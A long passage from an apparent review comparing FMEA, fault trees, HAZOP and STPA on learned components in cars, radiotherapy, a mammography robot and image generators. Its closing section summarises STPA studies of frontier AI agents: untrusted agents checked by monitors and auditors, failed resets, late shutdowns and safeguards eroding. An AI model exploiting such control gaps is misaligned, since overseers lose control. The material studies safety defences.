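The tree also treats conditions as failures. Occlusion has a probability of 49.50% and is one of eight events under an OR gate, any of which is enough to make detection fail. Read literally, the tree implies that detection fails at least 49.50% of the time. The basic event should be a detector failure caused by occlusion, which is much rarer than occlusion itself.

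Independence matters most for camera errors and lidar errors because they are the only pair under an AND gate in this tree. Dai says environmental interference could disable both sensors, but the added arrows lead only to missed objects. The calculation for two detectors applies directly here, and the tree probably understates how often both sensors fail together.

The Bayesian network improved the fault tree's calculations but was not used to identify the tree's events. Dai describes choosing the conditions and insufficiencies with help from experts, starting from a list in ISO 21448. A Bayesian network built on an FMEA or STPA could contain the same events.

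### Failure modes of perception

FMEA gives analysts little help in finding failure modes, as Teikari complained, and a learned detector has no familiar ones such as corrosion or a short circuit. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts HAZOP to provide a list of failure modes. Molloy and McDermid consider STPA useful for a whole vehicle, but prefer HAZOP for perception because it follows the flow of information from sensors to decisions.

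Molloy and McDermid started with 11 standard guidewords, dropped "before" and "after", and added "intermittent". They gave the remaining words new meanings. "No" means that the system fails to identify something relevant in the scene, "as well as" means that it identifies something that isn't there, and "other than" means that it puts an object in the wrong class. They illustrated the guidewords with real errors. One Tesla mistook a cloud formation for a crossing truck, another mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, and a system for guiding aircraft on the ground mistook joints in the concrete for painted lines.

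Their example of "late" and "intermittent" is the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected the danger of a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Until then it had repeatedly changed its classification of her, discarding the record of her movement each time. As a result, it predicted at one point that she would travel along a turning lane when she was crossing the road. The unstable classification was a functional insufficiency, but the rule for discarding the record made it far more dangerous. An analyst could find the unstable classification by applying "intermittent" to the detector's output, but would need to know how the tracking software worked to find the rule that completed this interaction hazard.

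Molloy and McDermid also sort failures of perception into five categories:

1. The system does not recognise that a sensor has failed or degraded.
2. An object appears in the sensor data, but the system does not detect it.
3. The system detects an object, cannot classify it and rejects it.
4. The system puts the object in the wrong class.
5. The system detects something that does not exist, or badly misjudges its shape, position or movement.

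An FMEA team could use these as failure modes. They separate problems that need different remedies. More training pictures may help if an object goes undetected, but if it was detected and then rejected, the rejection rule needs to change. In the emergency brake FMEA above, both would fall under "does not report a pedestrian who is in the picture".

However, the guidewords would be a poor unit for counting because they overlap. "No", "less" and "part of" all cover objects that the system misses, so one undetected pedestrian could produce three entries. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge this and suggest that, with experience, several of the words may reduce to false positives and false negatives.

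Their worked example, a lane-keeping system, examines perception outputs, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead, without tracing errors to particular network layers, but it still produces useful requirements. Applying "reverse" to distance gives a negative number, which is impossible for a vehicle ahead, so the system should detect and reject such values. Molloy and McDermid mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

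### An FMEA of the training data

*Assessing the Safety of Intelligent Systems* (Journal of System Safety, 2023), by engineers from a US Army research centre and a contractor, proposes applying FMEA to the data set. Each row would cover a property or source of the data instead of a part of the machine. The team would record what happens to the trained model, and then to the system, if that property or source is missing or wrong.

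The engineers object to judging a data set mainly by how many examples it has of each property. Having too few examples of pedestrians at night can lead to a death, while having equally few examples of unusual road signs may matter much less. They would therefore do the FMEA before data collection, so that collectors look for the safety-critical cases first. Afterwards the team would check the data against the FMEA worksheet, fill gaps with synthetic data or additional requirements, and report any remaining gaps to the certification authority.

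The Journal of System Safety article proposes a method but does not test it on a data set. Its sample rows come from CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 ways computer vision can go wrong. Engineers would still need to add the effect on the trained model and, where data exist, the probability. The example FMEA is thus a HAZOP with new columns, which shows that a method's name places few limits on what it can contain.

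### Confidence scores and unfamiliar roads

A learned component usually outputs a confidence score, which designers can use as a safeguard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) works through an example from the chip company Qualcomm. A car offers hands-off driving only on motorways, and learned perception software helps determine whether it is on one. If the software mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway, the car offers the feature, the driver lets go of the wheel, and the car may leave its lane.

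A HARA rated this event S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a sum of 6, which is too low for any safety integrity level under ISO 26262. Abbaspour and colleagues then analysed the same scenario under ISO 21448, which calls for a closer look at the remaining risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero. They used a cause tree, which works backwards much like a fault tree, to trace a possible collision to a learning problem in the perception software. Even skilled analysts following ISO 26262 would not have examined the error further.

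The analysis yields numerical requirements as a proof of concept. At least five times a second, the software must calculate a confidence score for whether the car is on a suitable road. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow down within 100 milliseconds.

This safeguard works only if the score falls when the software is wrong. Molloy and McDermid warn that learned models are often overconfident about inputs that were rare in training, and Pavlitska and colleagues describe a plausibility problem in which models have high confidence in impossible outputs. The score could therefore stay above 0.80 on an unfamiliar road while the car is outside the conditions it was designed for. In STPA this is a control flaw, because the feedback that should correct the controller's picture of the world contains the same error as the picture. An FMEA could include it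 as the failure mode "confidence too high". A fault tree would make the car look far safer than it is if it treated failures of the detector and its confidence check as independent events.

Another requirement shows how hard it is to specify a learned component. Abbaspour and colleagues require at least 99% of classifications to be correct and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the component makes 180,000 in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. If every score counts as a classification, the second limit is 1,800 times stricter than the first. Whether an error counts as a component failure therefore depends on which limit the analyst applies.

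Abbaspour and colleagues recommend FTA, FMEA, STPA and HAZOP, among other methods, for analysing learned models. They do not rank them.

### Separating the method from the level of detail

For each of the five limitations that Pavlitska and colleagues list, the table gives the closest published entry in each analysis. The DeepSTPA column covers only the examples printed in the DeepSTPA paper.

| Limitation | DeepSTPA | Dai's fault trees | Molloy and McDermid's HAZOP |
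|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Poor generalisation, as a cause | Unseen object types; rare driving scenarios | No guideword of its own |
| Efficiency | None | Delayed response to obstacles | "Late" |
| Explainability | None | None | None |
| Plausibility | None | Non-existent object reported | "As well as"; "reverse" |
| Robustness | "Perturbed" as a type of unsafe control action, without an example | Weather; cyberattack | "Intermittent" |

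Most of the gaps come from which parts of the system the analysts examined. Molloy and McDermid examined outputs, so poor generalisation has no guideword of its own and would appear as a cause under several guidewords. DeepSTPA's examples concentrate on training and layers and include no output that arrives too late, although lateness falls under one of STPA's four standard types of unsafe control action. Explainability is an exception because it is hard to express as an event in a fault tree or a deviation in a HAZOP. STPA could treat a lack of it as missing feedback to the developers.

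None of these works gives two methods the same detailed model of one network. An invented case can show what would still differ if someone did. Suppose the car with two learned detectors has these problems:

- The people who labelled the training pictures did not mark pedestrians who were more than half hidden, and both detectors learned from those pictures.
- Each detector also has a weakness of its own.
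- The developers set a high confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian, in order to reduce false alarms.

All three methods have room for every one of these facts, so a comparison that counted them would end in a draw.

A fault tree would show best why the labels matter. Let L be a miss caused by the labels, and let X and Y be misses from the two detectors' own weaknesses. Leaving the threshold aside, the car misses the pedestrian if

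(L + X) × (L + Y) = L + (X × Y)

L is a minimal cut set by itself, so the second detector offers no protection against it. This result appears only if the analyst enters L as the same event under both detectors, rather than as a separate labelling error for each.

In an FMEA, the team would list the flawed labels in a row with a severity score and a remedy, such as relabelling the pictures. The occurrence score is awkward to assign because the flaw is always present in every car. The team would have to rate how often the car meets a half-hidden pedestrian, which depends on where people drive it.

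STPA would be most useful for the threshold. If the analyst treats setting it as a control action by the developers, the four types of unsafe control action lead to questions about both a threshold so high that the car misses people and one so low that it brakes for posters. A team working from an FMEA row that begins with "misses pedestrian" may be inclined to lower the threshold, but the resulting false braking would belong in a different row.

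## Comparisons across separate analyses of medical and robotic systems

Hospitals that introduce a new kind of radiotherapy often analyse its hazards before treating anyone with it, and many publish the analysis. One hospital may choose FMEA and another STPA for the same model of machine. Researchers can then compare the two papers without doing either analysis themselves.

This design takes few resources, but it has a serious weakness, which is that other factors change along with the method. Two hospitals also differ in their staff, patients and connected software, and any of these could explain a difference in the findings. The Stuttgart experiment, by contrast, rotated its student groups to keep differences in skill from distorting the comparison of methods.

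### Remaking a treatment plan while the patient waits

Radiotherapy usually takes many sessions over days or weeks, and between sessions the bladder fills, tumours shrink and organs shift. In conventional treatment, staff plan the radiation from a scan made beforehand. In online adaptive radiotherapy, they take a new image at each session and remake the plan while the patient lies on the treatment couch.

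Several of the published analyses concern Ethos, a machine made by Varian. A session runs roughly as follows:

1. The machine takes a quick CT scan.
2. The software deforms the original planning scan to fit the new one, so that it can calculate doses.
3. The software draws contours, which are outlines of the target and the nearby organs.
4. A doctor checks the contours and corrects them.
5. The software computes a new plan, the doctor chooses between it and the old one, and a physicist checks the dose.
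6. The machine delivers the radiation.

Step 3 contains the clearest learned component. According to *Adaptive Radiation Therapy for Head and Neck Cancer*, Ethos contours the daily image with either artificial intelligence or deformable image registration, which mathematically warps one image to match another. A bad contour can therefore come from a learned component or from a conventional calculation.

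### An STPA in Boston

Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) analysed the Ethos machine at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*. The hospital uses Ethos with MOSAIQ, a record system from another manufacturer, so staff have to carry information between the two. *Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi‐vendor environment* describes the extra work this combination creates, such as therapists having to record each treatment in MOSAIQ by hand.

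Four physicists, a trainee physicist and two treatment planners did the STPA. None of them had used Ethos on patients before, and they continued the analysis through the first year of treatments. In their control structure, the staff control the software systems. The team identified 119 control actions, asked STPA's four standard questions about them, and found 496 unsafe control actions.

The team asked four questions about each of 119 actions, 476 in all, and found about one unsafe control action per question. Dividing the work into more actions would have raised the total number of unsafe control actions.

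Foote and colleagues assigned the unsafe control actions to five hazards, and one action could lead to several. Their percentages are shares of all 731 assignments, so they understate the share of actions that could lead to each hazard. The last column below corrects this, assuming that the team assigned no action to the same hazard twice.

| Hazard | Assignments | Share of 731 assignments | Share of 496 unsafe control actions |
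|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow under stress or delayed | 448 | 61.3% | 90% |
| Radiation delivered incorrectly | 262 | 35.8% | 53% |
| Possible injury other than from radiation | 19 | 2.6% | 4% |
| Equipment under stress | 2 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Staff exposed to radiation | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Delays matter more here than in most hospital work, because the patient's organs move during the wait and the new plan can go out of date.

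The team also coded twelve recurring causes. Accidental omission, rushing and poor training account for 53% of the 2,026 times a code appears. Foote and colleagues consider it notable that most unsafe control actions come from interactions between users and the system rather than from system failures. However, this result was almost certain because only staff give commands in their control structure, so every unsafe command comes from a person. Software can still appear as a cause, since "software failure or downtime" is one of the twelve codes.

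STPA also allows software to be a controller. Hindmarsh, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, analysed a machine that follows the target's movement during treatment, and included the machine's own systems as controllers in their control structure. They found 108 unsafe control actions and 595 loss scenarios from only 21 control actions. Of these scenarios, 176 concern five control actions tied to motion tracking, such as automatically pausing the beam. They still treated the manufacturer's software as a black box, because a hospital can change its settings but not its internal workings.

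### An FMEA in Würzburg

Foote and colleagues compare their results with earlier FMEAs of Ethos only in general terms, without matching individual entries. They report that both methods point to staff who do not review all the information or who lack training on the system.

One of those FMEAs comes from the university hospital in Würzburg, Germany, where Wegener, Käthner and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis*, revised a list of 122 failure modes that their team had drawn up before the first treatment. During the first year, which included 400 adaptive sessions, staff logged every irregularity they noticed, including errors that routine checks caught in time. The team merged some old entries and added new ones, ending with 111. Doctors, physicists and therapists scored these, and the team used the average scores to calculate risk priority numbers, which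 have a maximum of 1,000.

The top entry, at 102.4, is a case where the doctor who knows the patient is unexpectedly away and a colleague adapts the plan without knowing how that patient's contours should look. The second, at 95.2, is a mistake in recording treatments by hand, which could lead to a patient receiving the wrong number of sessions. Staff had to record treatments by hand even though this hospital's record system comes from Varian, which also makes Ethos. They missed this step at least 27 times in the first year, all in non-adaptive treatments. The manual work that Foote and colleagues attribute to combining two manufacturers' systems can therefore also arise with one manufacturer.

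"Software-generated target volumes incorrect" ranks only 19th, with a score of 43.2. Yet inadequate target contours from the software accounted for 24 of the 66 irregularities that staff logged in adaptive treatments, more than any other problem. The low rank may still be reasonable, because a doctor reviews the contours at every session and will catch many of the errors, which should keep the detection score low. But the rank then depends on the doctor's review as well as the software, and it would no longer hold if the doctor began to approve contours without looking closely.

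Wegener and colleagues point out that poor contours also force doctors to do more editing by hand, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. The FMEA lists incorrect edits by doctors separately, ranked 15th with a score of 50.8, even though improving the software's contours would reduce both risks.

The log does not show how many of these problems came from the learned component. In the 24 cases, simply moving the old outline to its new position gave better results, so the fault may have been in how the software deformed the outline. Another entry, in which the software mistook lymph nodes for bowel, looks more like an error by a trained network.

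### The two analyses side by side

The table compares some of the highest-ranked Würzburg failure modes with the closest results that Foote and colleagues report.

| Würzburg failure mode | Rank | Score | Closest result from Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in doctor does not know the patient's details | 1 | 102.4 | "Communication breakdown" as a cause; a note after each session for the next team as a remedy |
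| Treatment not recorded by hand, or recorded without having happened | 2 | 95.2 | Unsafe control actions when staff record the treatment in MOSAIQ |
| Wrong or outdated planning template | 5 | 68.1 | Unsafe control actions when the planner enters the treatment's aims in Ethos |
| Air bubbles in the body distort the scan used to calculate dose | 14 | 51.0 | None reported |
| Doctor edits the target contour incorrectly | 15 | 50.8 | Many unsafe control actions in contouring the daily image |
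| Software draws the target contour incorrectly | 19 | 43.2 | "Incorrect contours" as a consequence, but no unsafe control action by the software |

The human errors have counterparts in both analyses, but the two entries about the software's own output have weak counterparts or none, because the software in the Boston control structure cannot give commands. The papers don't include enough of either analysis to calculate the overlap. Wegener and colleagues print 20 of their 111 failure modes, and Foote and colleagues print the full analysis of only one of 119 control actions.

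Both teams treat the contouring software as a black box whose output a doctor has to check, and neither analyses it as a learned component or mentions training data. Wegener and colleagues still found a way around one weakness. The software adapted target outlines poorly when they already included a safety margin, so they prefer to contour the smaller region without the margin and have the software calculate and add the margin. Users can find such a functional insufficiency by keeping a log, but they cannot tell from the log which future patients the software will contour badly.

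FMEAs of this treatment also consist largely of problems with people and procedures, so the Boston results are weak evidence that STPA is especially good at finding such problems. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy*, Balaji, Wegener and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 FMEAs, five of them on Ethos, which contained 300 failure modes. They classified 144 as human or process factors and 124 as contouring problems, but only 35 as problems with data quality. Hospitals use process FMEA, which examines the steps of a treatment, and people carry out most of those steps.

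The pooled FMEAs also include a feedback problem, a control flaw in STPA terms, which defenders of STPA would expect their method to find. In older versions of Ethos, users cannot inspect how the software has deformed the planning scan, so an error in the deformation can enter the dose calculation unnoticed.

### Which analysis predicted more?

Both hospitals report how well their analysis matched what happened in use. Foote and colleagues write that after more than 600 sessions, staff had seen no unsafe control action that wasn't already listed. Wegener and colleagues found several failures missing from their first FMEA. In one, the patient's anatomy had changed so much that the target no longer fitted within the treatment field. In another, a few accidental clicks stopped the software from updating certain contours.

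The hospitals tested their analyses differently, so their results do not establish that STPA predicts better. The Würzburg team compared a list finished before the first treatment with a systematic log. The Boston team kept adding to its analysis during the first year, so it could include problems it had not predicted, and Foote and colleagues describe no comparable log. The Boston entries may also have been broader. An unsafe control action such as "the planner provides the plan incorrectly" would cover a target that does not fit the field, but it would not prompt a reader to check the target's length.

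### How much the totals vary under one method

Different teams using the same method can reach very different totals, which makes comparisons between separate analyses less reliable. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) lists two earlier STPAs of Ethos, one with 18 unsafe control actions and one with 119. Foote and colleagues found 496. Compared with the 111 failure modes in the Würzburg FMEA, the three STPA totals are about a sixth as large, slightly larger, and over four times as large. Part of this range comes from scope, because the analysis with 18 focused on how staff make decisions during treatment.

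FMEA scores vary widely too. The review includes a study of three Brazilian clinics that used FMEA on radiosurgery, a very precise form of radiotherapy. Two of the clinics listed similar numbers of failure modes (135 and 146), but 22 of the first clinic's had a risk priority number of 100 or more, compared with 110 of the second's. (The third clinic's figures must contain an error, since they include more high-risk failure modes than failure modes in total.) The clinics may have had different risks, or their staff may have used the scales differently.

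Hindmarsh and colleagues advise against comparing risk priority numbers across sites for this reason. They had planned to compare the studies' results but found too little overlap between the studies.

### Studies with two methods on one workflow

The review covers 62 studies published up to mid-2024. Of these, 48 used standard FMEA, six used variants of it and six used STPA. Eleven used fault trees, nine of them with FMEA. Those nine followed an American task group's guidance, which presents the two methods as complementary, so they were not designed to test which works better.

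Only one of the 62 studies combined FMEA with STPA. In 2016, Pawlicki, Leveson and colleagues applied both to radiosurgery. They found 132 failure modes with FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions and 472 causal scenarios with STPA. Foote and colleagues summarise the conclusion as a warning not to expect the same results from both methods. They add that STPA suits new systems, whose failure modes are not yet known. Because both methods were applied to the same workflow, the study's design is stronger than a comparison between hospitals. However, the totals count different things, and Leveson developed STPA. Neither summary of the study mentions a learned component.

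The review also includes a study closer to the subject of learned components, in which Nealon and colleagues (2022) applied FMEA and a fault tree to a tool that automatically contours scans and plans treatments. They found 290 failure modes, 126 of them specific to the tool's workflow, and rated 21 of those as high-risk. The review does not report what the fault tree added. An earlier FMEA of the same tool had found 68 failure modes with 113 possible causes, so even for a single tool the total depends on the team, the scope and the level of detail.

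### A robot that supports patients during mammography

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of separate hospitals by using two methods on one system. Their prototype, MammoBot, has two robotic arms that support patients who cannot hold the position needed for a breast X-ray. Staff cannot hold these patients because of the radiation. Thermal sensors estimate the patient's posture, and force sensors help the arms adjust their grip.

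The team used STPA and SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer-based systems, but neither FMEA nor fault trees. For SHARD, they considered whether each of 18 actions and decisions in the procedure could be omitted, happen when it should not, come too early or too late, or have a wrong value. Their table has 77 entries, 33 of them rated as high hazards. They then limited the STPA to unsafe actions by the radiographer and the patient, because SHARD had already covered technical faults. It produced 35 unsafe control actions and seven general user errors, such as trusting the automation too much.

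Because the work was divided this way, readers cannot tell from the totals which method finds more. The requirements are more informative because Stefanakos and colleagues record which method led to each one. Becker and colleagues do not record this in their lane centering report.

| Requirements | SHARD only | STPA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 7 |

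The column for STPA alone probably lists too many requirements, because three of its seven resemble recommendations in the SHARD table. One is to check on the patient's wellbeing before each exposure, and the SHARD table recommends a mandatory check before each new step. Another is to relax the arms automatically after imaging, and the SHARD table recommends an automatic switch to a compliant mode once conditions are safe. The SHARD table also proposes showing when an automated posture estimate is not yet stable, which is close to a third requirement credited to STPA. Moving these three to the last column, which covers both methods, would leave four for STPA alone and ten for both.

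Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that many of the hazards come from bad timing and misunderstandings rather than component failures. Much of the evidence on timing comes from SHARD, where 26 of the 77 entries concern something that happens too early or too late. A method descended from HAZOP can therefore find interaction hazards if its guidewords cover timing.

The methods did complement each other for posture detection. The SHARD table lists the radiographer's review as one of the protections against a wrongly detected posture. The STPA includes a scenario in which the radiographer trusts the system too much and accepts an unstable posture. An engineer who had only the SHARD table might rely on a check that often fails.

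Stefanakos and colleagues describe MammoBot as embodied AI but do not state whether its posture detection is learned. The SHARD table lists misclassification, blocked sensors and poor lighting as causes of a wrongly detected posture, but not gaps in training data. If the detector is learned, such gaps would be a concern because MammoBot is meant for wheelchair users and others with limited upper-body strength, whose postures may be rare in the training data.

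## FMEA and STPA on generative models

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image model, which produces pictures from a written description called a prompt. This system certainly contains a learned component, but it is unclear whether the mammography robot does.

They looked for social and ethical harms, such as sexual images of real people made without their consent, or a tool that works well for some cultural groups and badly for others. They kept both methods in their standard form to see whether techniques designed for physical accidents would also reveal these problems. A year earlier, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, had interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about the idea. They concluded that FMEA and STPA could help structure this kind of risk work but would be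 hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

### One lead analyst, six analyses

The study has three scopes:

1. preparing the training data, from the source data sets to the finished training set
2. combining the model with a filter for prompts and a filter for finished images, to make a public demo
3. use of the demo by a filmmaker who is making a video for a client

The first author led an FMEA and an STPA of each scope, and three co-authors commented on successive versions. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours, compared with about 560 hours for Kölln's STPA of automated vehicles.

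Rismani and colleagues had to collect information about the system that safety analysts in a company usually know first-hand. They held workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries, interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed text-to-image models, and read published material. For the filtering steps, they relied on the public description of the data behind Parti, one such model. They used all these sources for both FMEA and STPA.

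Having the same person lead both analyses rules out differences in skill, but ideas from one could carry over into the other and make the two lists more alike.

Rismani and colleagues did not analyse the model's architecture, which they consider hard to divide into components or to draw as a control structure. They examined how developers select its training data, which DeepSTPA also covers with its development loops.

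### Forty-seven findings each

| Scope | What the FMEA covered | Failure modes | What the STPA covered | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 6 filtering steps | 22 | 4 of 6 control actions | 22 |
| Combining model and filters | 3 functions | 14 | 6 control actions | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 3 of 7 steps | 11 | 3 control actions | 9 |
| Total | | 47 | | 47 |

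The equal totals, which the paper does not calculate, are a coincidence and not evidence that the methods find the same problems. Rismani and colleagues call their analyses a proof of concept and describe several of the lists as non-exhaustive. If an analyst stops once a list has enough items to illustrate the method, its length depends on when the analyst stopped as well as on what the method can find.

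They also did not calculate the overlap. The 94 entries could describe as few as 47 different problems, if every entry had a match, or as many as 94, if none did. The paper's figure of "50+" failures and hazards fits almost any overlap. Readers cannot calculate the overlap from the published tables, which contain only 9 of the 47 failure modes and 19 of the 47 unsafe control actions. The appendix table for data preparation repeats eight entries from the second scope by mistake, so only two of the 22 unsafe control actions for data preparation appear in a table.

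For the third scope, the paper does print all nine unsafe control actions, and they show how much the results depend on what each analysis covered. The FMEA covered entering prompts, generating images and selecting images. Three of the nine unsafe control actions concern the client's instructions to the filmmaker, and two concern the finished video's message to its viewers. The FMEA could not have matched these five, because the analyst had excluded the steps that involve the client and the finished video. The STPA, in turn, has no control action for selecting an image, so it has no counterpart to the FMEA's entry for an artist who picks a picture that could harm an audience.

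### Shared and separate findings

The table compares some of the problems that the paper describes in enough detail to match.

| Problem | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| A language filter removes newly coined English words | Failure mode | Unsafe control action |
| Nobody updates the prompt filter | Cause of a failure mode | Unsafe control action |
| The prompt filter blocks harmless prompts | Failure mode | Unsafe control action |
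| The product team has no filtering requirements when it needs them | Cause: no requirement exists | Unsafe control action: the requirements come too late |
| The product team does not see the output filter's results | None in the published rows | Cause of an unsafe control action |
| The client gives the filmmaker unclear instructions | Outside the steps examined | Unsafe control action |
| The artist selects a harmful image | Failure mode | No control action for selection |

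The most interesting problem that Rismani and colleagues found with both methods concerns the language filter. Developers use it to remove non-English text from the training data, but a filter that does not recognise recent words will also remove new English words and words used mainly in particular social groups. The model then has little chance to learn what those words mean. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool may work worst for artists from those groups. Rismani and colleagues had not seen this problem widely discussed for text-to-image models. It is a functional insufficiency because the filter's vocabulary is too narrow.

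The outdated prompt filter is listed as a cause in the FMEA and as an unsafe control action in the STPA, so comparing only the FMEA's failure modes with the STPA's unsafe control actions would miss that both analyses include it.

FMEA worked well on the filtering steps. The analyst asked how each step could fail entirely (which produced six failure modes), do too little (six), do too much (six) or do something unintended (four). Twelve of the 22 failure modes had clear social or ethical implications, and the other ten were performance problems, such as a training set too small to produce good images.

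The FMEA also ranked the failures. For the filter that removes sensitive data, the published scores are:

| Failure | Cause | RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Removes too little | Wrong threshold | 315 |
| Removes harmless data as well | Wrong threshold | 112 |
| Removes nothing | No requirement to filter | 80 |

A filter that removes nothing has the highest severity, 10, but the lowest score, because the developers check before training that somebody has filtered the data. A weak filter would pass that check. The ranking is based on one lead analyst's estimates, but it identifies the failure that existing checks are more likely to miss.

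STPA contributed more on the relations between teams, where it found a control flaw in each scope. In the first scope, the "responsible ML team", which sets ethical and legal rules for the data, may give its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to build the filters. This delay could lead to all three of the scope's hazards: poor training data, harmful content and a lack of diversity. In the second scope, the product team adjusts the model but does not see the results of the output filter, so it may keep incorrect limits on the model.

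Rismani and colleagues suggest that the literature rarely covers such problems because companies keep their internal processes confidential. This confidentiality also weakens their check for novelty, which compared the findings with published work, because late requirements may be new to the literature but familiar to people who have worked on product teams.

### Would a process FMEA have found the late requirements?

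All six steps in the FMEA of data preparation are filtering operations, so the list starts after the responsible ML team gives its filtering requirements to the product team. If the analyst had included that handover as a step, the same questions would have produced rows for requirements that never arrive, are incomplete or are too strict. The published worksheet already lists requirements that never arrive as a cause.

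Covering lateness requires one more question, but the study's FMEA did cover it, since one failure mode for the second scope is that the model takes a long time to generate an image. Hospital teams have also used process FMEA to find handover problems, such as the uninformed stand-in doctor at the top of the Würzburg list. An FMEA that included the handover would therefore very probably have found the late requirements.

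FMEA might even have ranked late requirements first. Suppose they have the same severity and occurrence scores as missing requirements, 10 and 4. The check before training would be less useful, because the data would have been filtered, but according to the old requirements. If this raised the detection score from 2 to 8, the risk priority number would be 320, slightly above the highest of the three published scores.

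Process FMEAs of model development exist. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the ML FMEA*, divide development into eleven steps and provide a template that links each step to causes of failure and known remedies. *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) reports on the method's use in practice. To find late handovers with any such template, a team needs to make sure the steps include the handovers.

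The missing feedback is harder to find with FMEA, because analysts consider how a step could go wrong, and a report that nobody sends is not a step. The detection scores could still lead them to it. Two rows for the prompt filter have a risk priority number of 294, with severity 6 and occurrence 7, which implies a detection score of 7. The only check listed is that the product team monitors user complaints. A team that wanted to lower the score could ask for a better source of information, such as the filter's own records, and would then discover that the product team does not receive them. The gap is easier to see in an STPA, because the diagram shows a controller with no feedback from the filter.

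STPA can also miss a handover if the diagram leaves it out. According to the interviews, lawyers are a third group that supplies requirements for the data, but the control structure has no separate box for them. The analysis therefore has no separate unsafe control action for legal advice that reaches the responsible ML team too late.

Rismani and colleagues recommend starting with STPA, since changing how the parts of a system interact is often harder than changing a single step. They suggest that people with an overview of the models and teams do the STPA, and that people who know a particular process well do the FMEA.

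### STPA of frontier AI systems

Later work has mostly used STPA alone. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which Rismani also led, adapts it to the development and use of AI systems. Several analyses from 2025 and 2026 apply it to agents, which are language models that act through software tools, for example by writing and running code. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examine agents that an AI company uses internally. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) covers agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines a hazard analysis tool that uses a language model.

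| Analysis | STPA compared with | Causes and problems it highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Mylius | An existing outline of a safety argument, without matched entries | Late shutdown; safeguards that do not take effect; wrong verdicts from human auditors |
| Carlucci and colleagues | Two other systems methods | Slow decisions; late or missing feedback |
| *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* | No second method | Control that weakens by degrees |
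| *Who Analyses the Analyser?* | No second method | Unrecorded use of the model; rules that change between runs |

None of the four compares STPA with an FMEA or a fault tree of the same system.

Mylius comes closest to comparing STPA with unstructured analysis. Mylius starts from a published outline of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the scenario, a company lets an agent that it does not fully trust do research on confidential code. Other models and human auditors check the agent's work, and a team of developers can shut the agent down. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. In the summary of a talk on the same subject, *STPA & AI Control*, Mylius (2025) describes the commonly overlooked factors as organisational, operational and human.

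The conclusion is plausible but untested, because nobody drew up an unstructured list of hazards for the same system. A safety case presents an argument, so the outline could have omitted a cause because it was outside the argument's scope. The STPA took its 18 hazards from an assumed threat model. According to Mylius, AI companies currently identify hazards through workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts. A fair test would give two teams the same description of the system, have one hold such a workshop and the other carry out an STPA, and then compare their findings.

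Mylius also uses a loose definition of the unsafe control actions being counted. Of the four selected for closer study, two would belong in loss scenarios under the *STPA Handbook*. One is a reset command that is sent but does not work, which the handbook would treat as a safe command that the system fails to carry out. The other is a report in which an auditor wrongly calls harmful work trustworthy, which is false feedback.

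*Who Analyses the Analyser?* claims to find hazards that classical STPA never raises, including a report that goes out with unresolved errors. The method is still STPA, but the paper applies it to the analyst's own tool, which most analysts do not do. An FMEA of the tool's steps might also have found an unrecorded use of the model. Analysing such tools is still useful because analysts increasingly let language models draft parts of their work. Carlucci and colleagues, for instance, used one model to propose loss scenarios and another to group them, and they warn that this can skew which scenarios people consider.

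### Three systems methods on one coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA, the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) and systems-theoretic early concept analysis (STECA) to a coding agent that can change its developer's own software. FRAM also appears in the four-method braking comparison. In a STECA, the analyst reads a description of a planned system and looks for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. Carlucci and colleagues worked from company documents, laws and research, and describe a generic company instead of a real one.

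The STECA produced about 50 items. Published documents describe four control actions, including pausing or restricting a model, without identifying who carries them out. Another four safeguards enforce policies, but the documents do not specify who writes those policies or keeps them current. The documents identify who may expand a model's use before a full audit, but not who may reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have assigned these responsibilities without publishing them.

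The STPA highlights delays, such as a safety team shutting down an agent only after it has produced harmful output. This can happen even when no component is broken, because the team recognised the problem but took too long to get a decision, or because the warning reached it late.

With FRAM, the analysts looked for ways that a well-designed set of controls could weaken through ordinary use. They describe four:

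- Staff grant exceptions, relax alerts and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once.
- The company introduces a more capable model while its monitoring is still set up for the old one.
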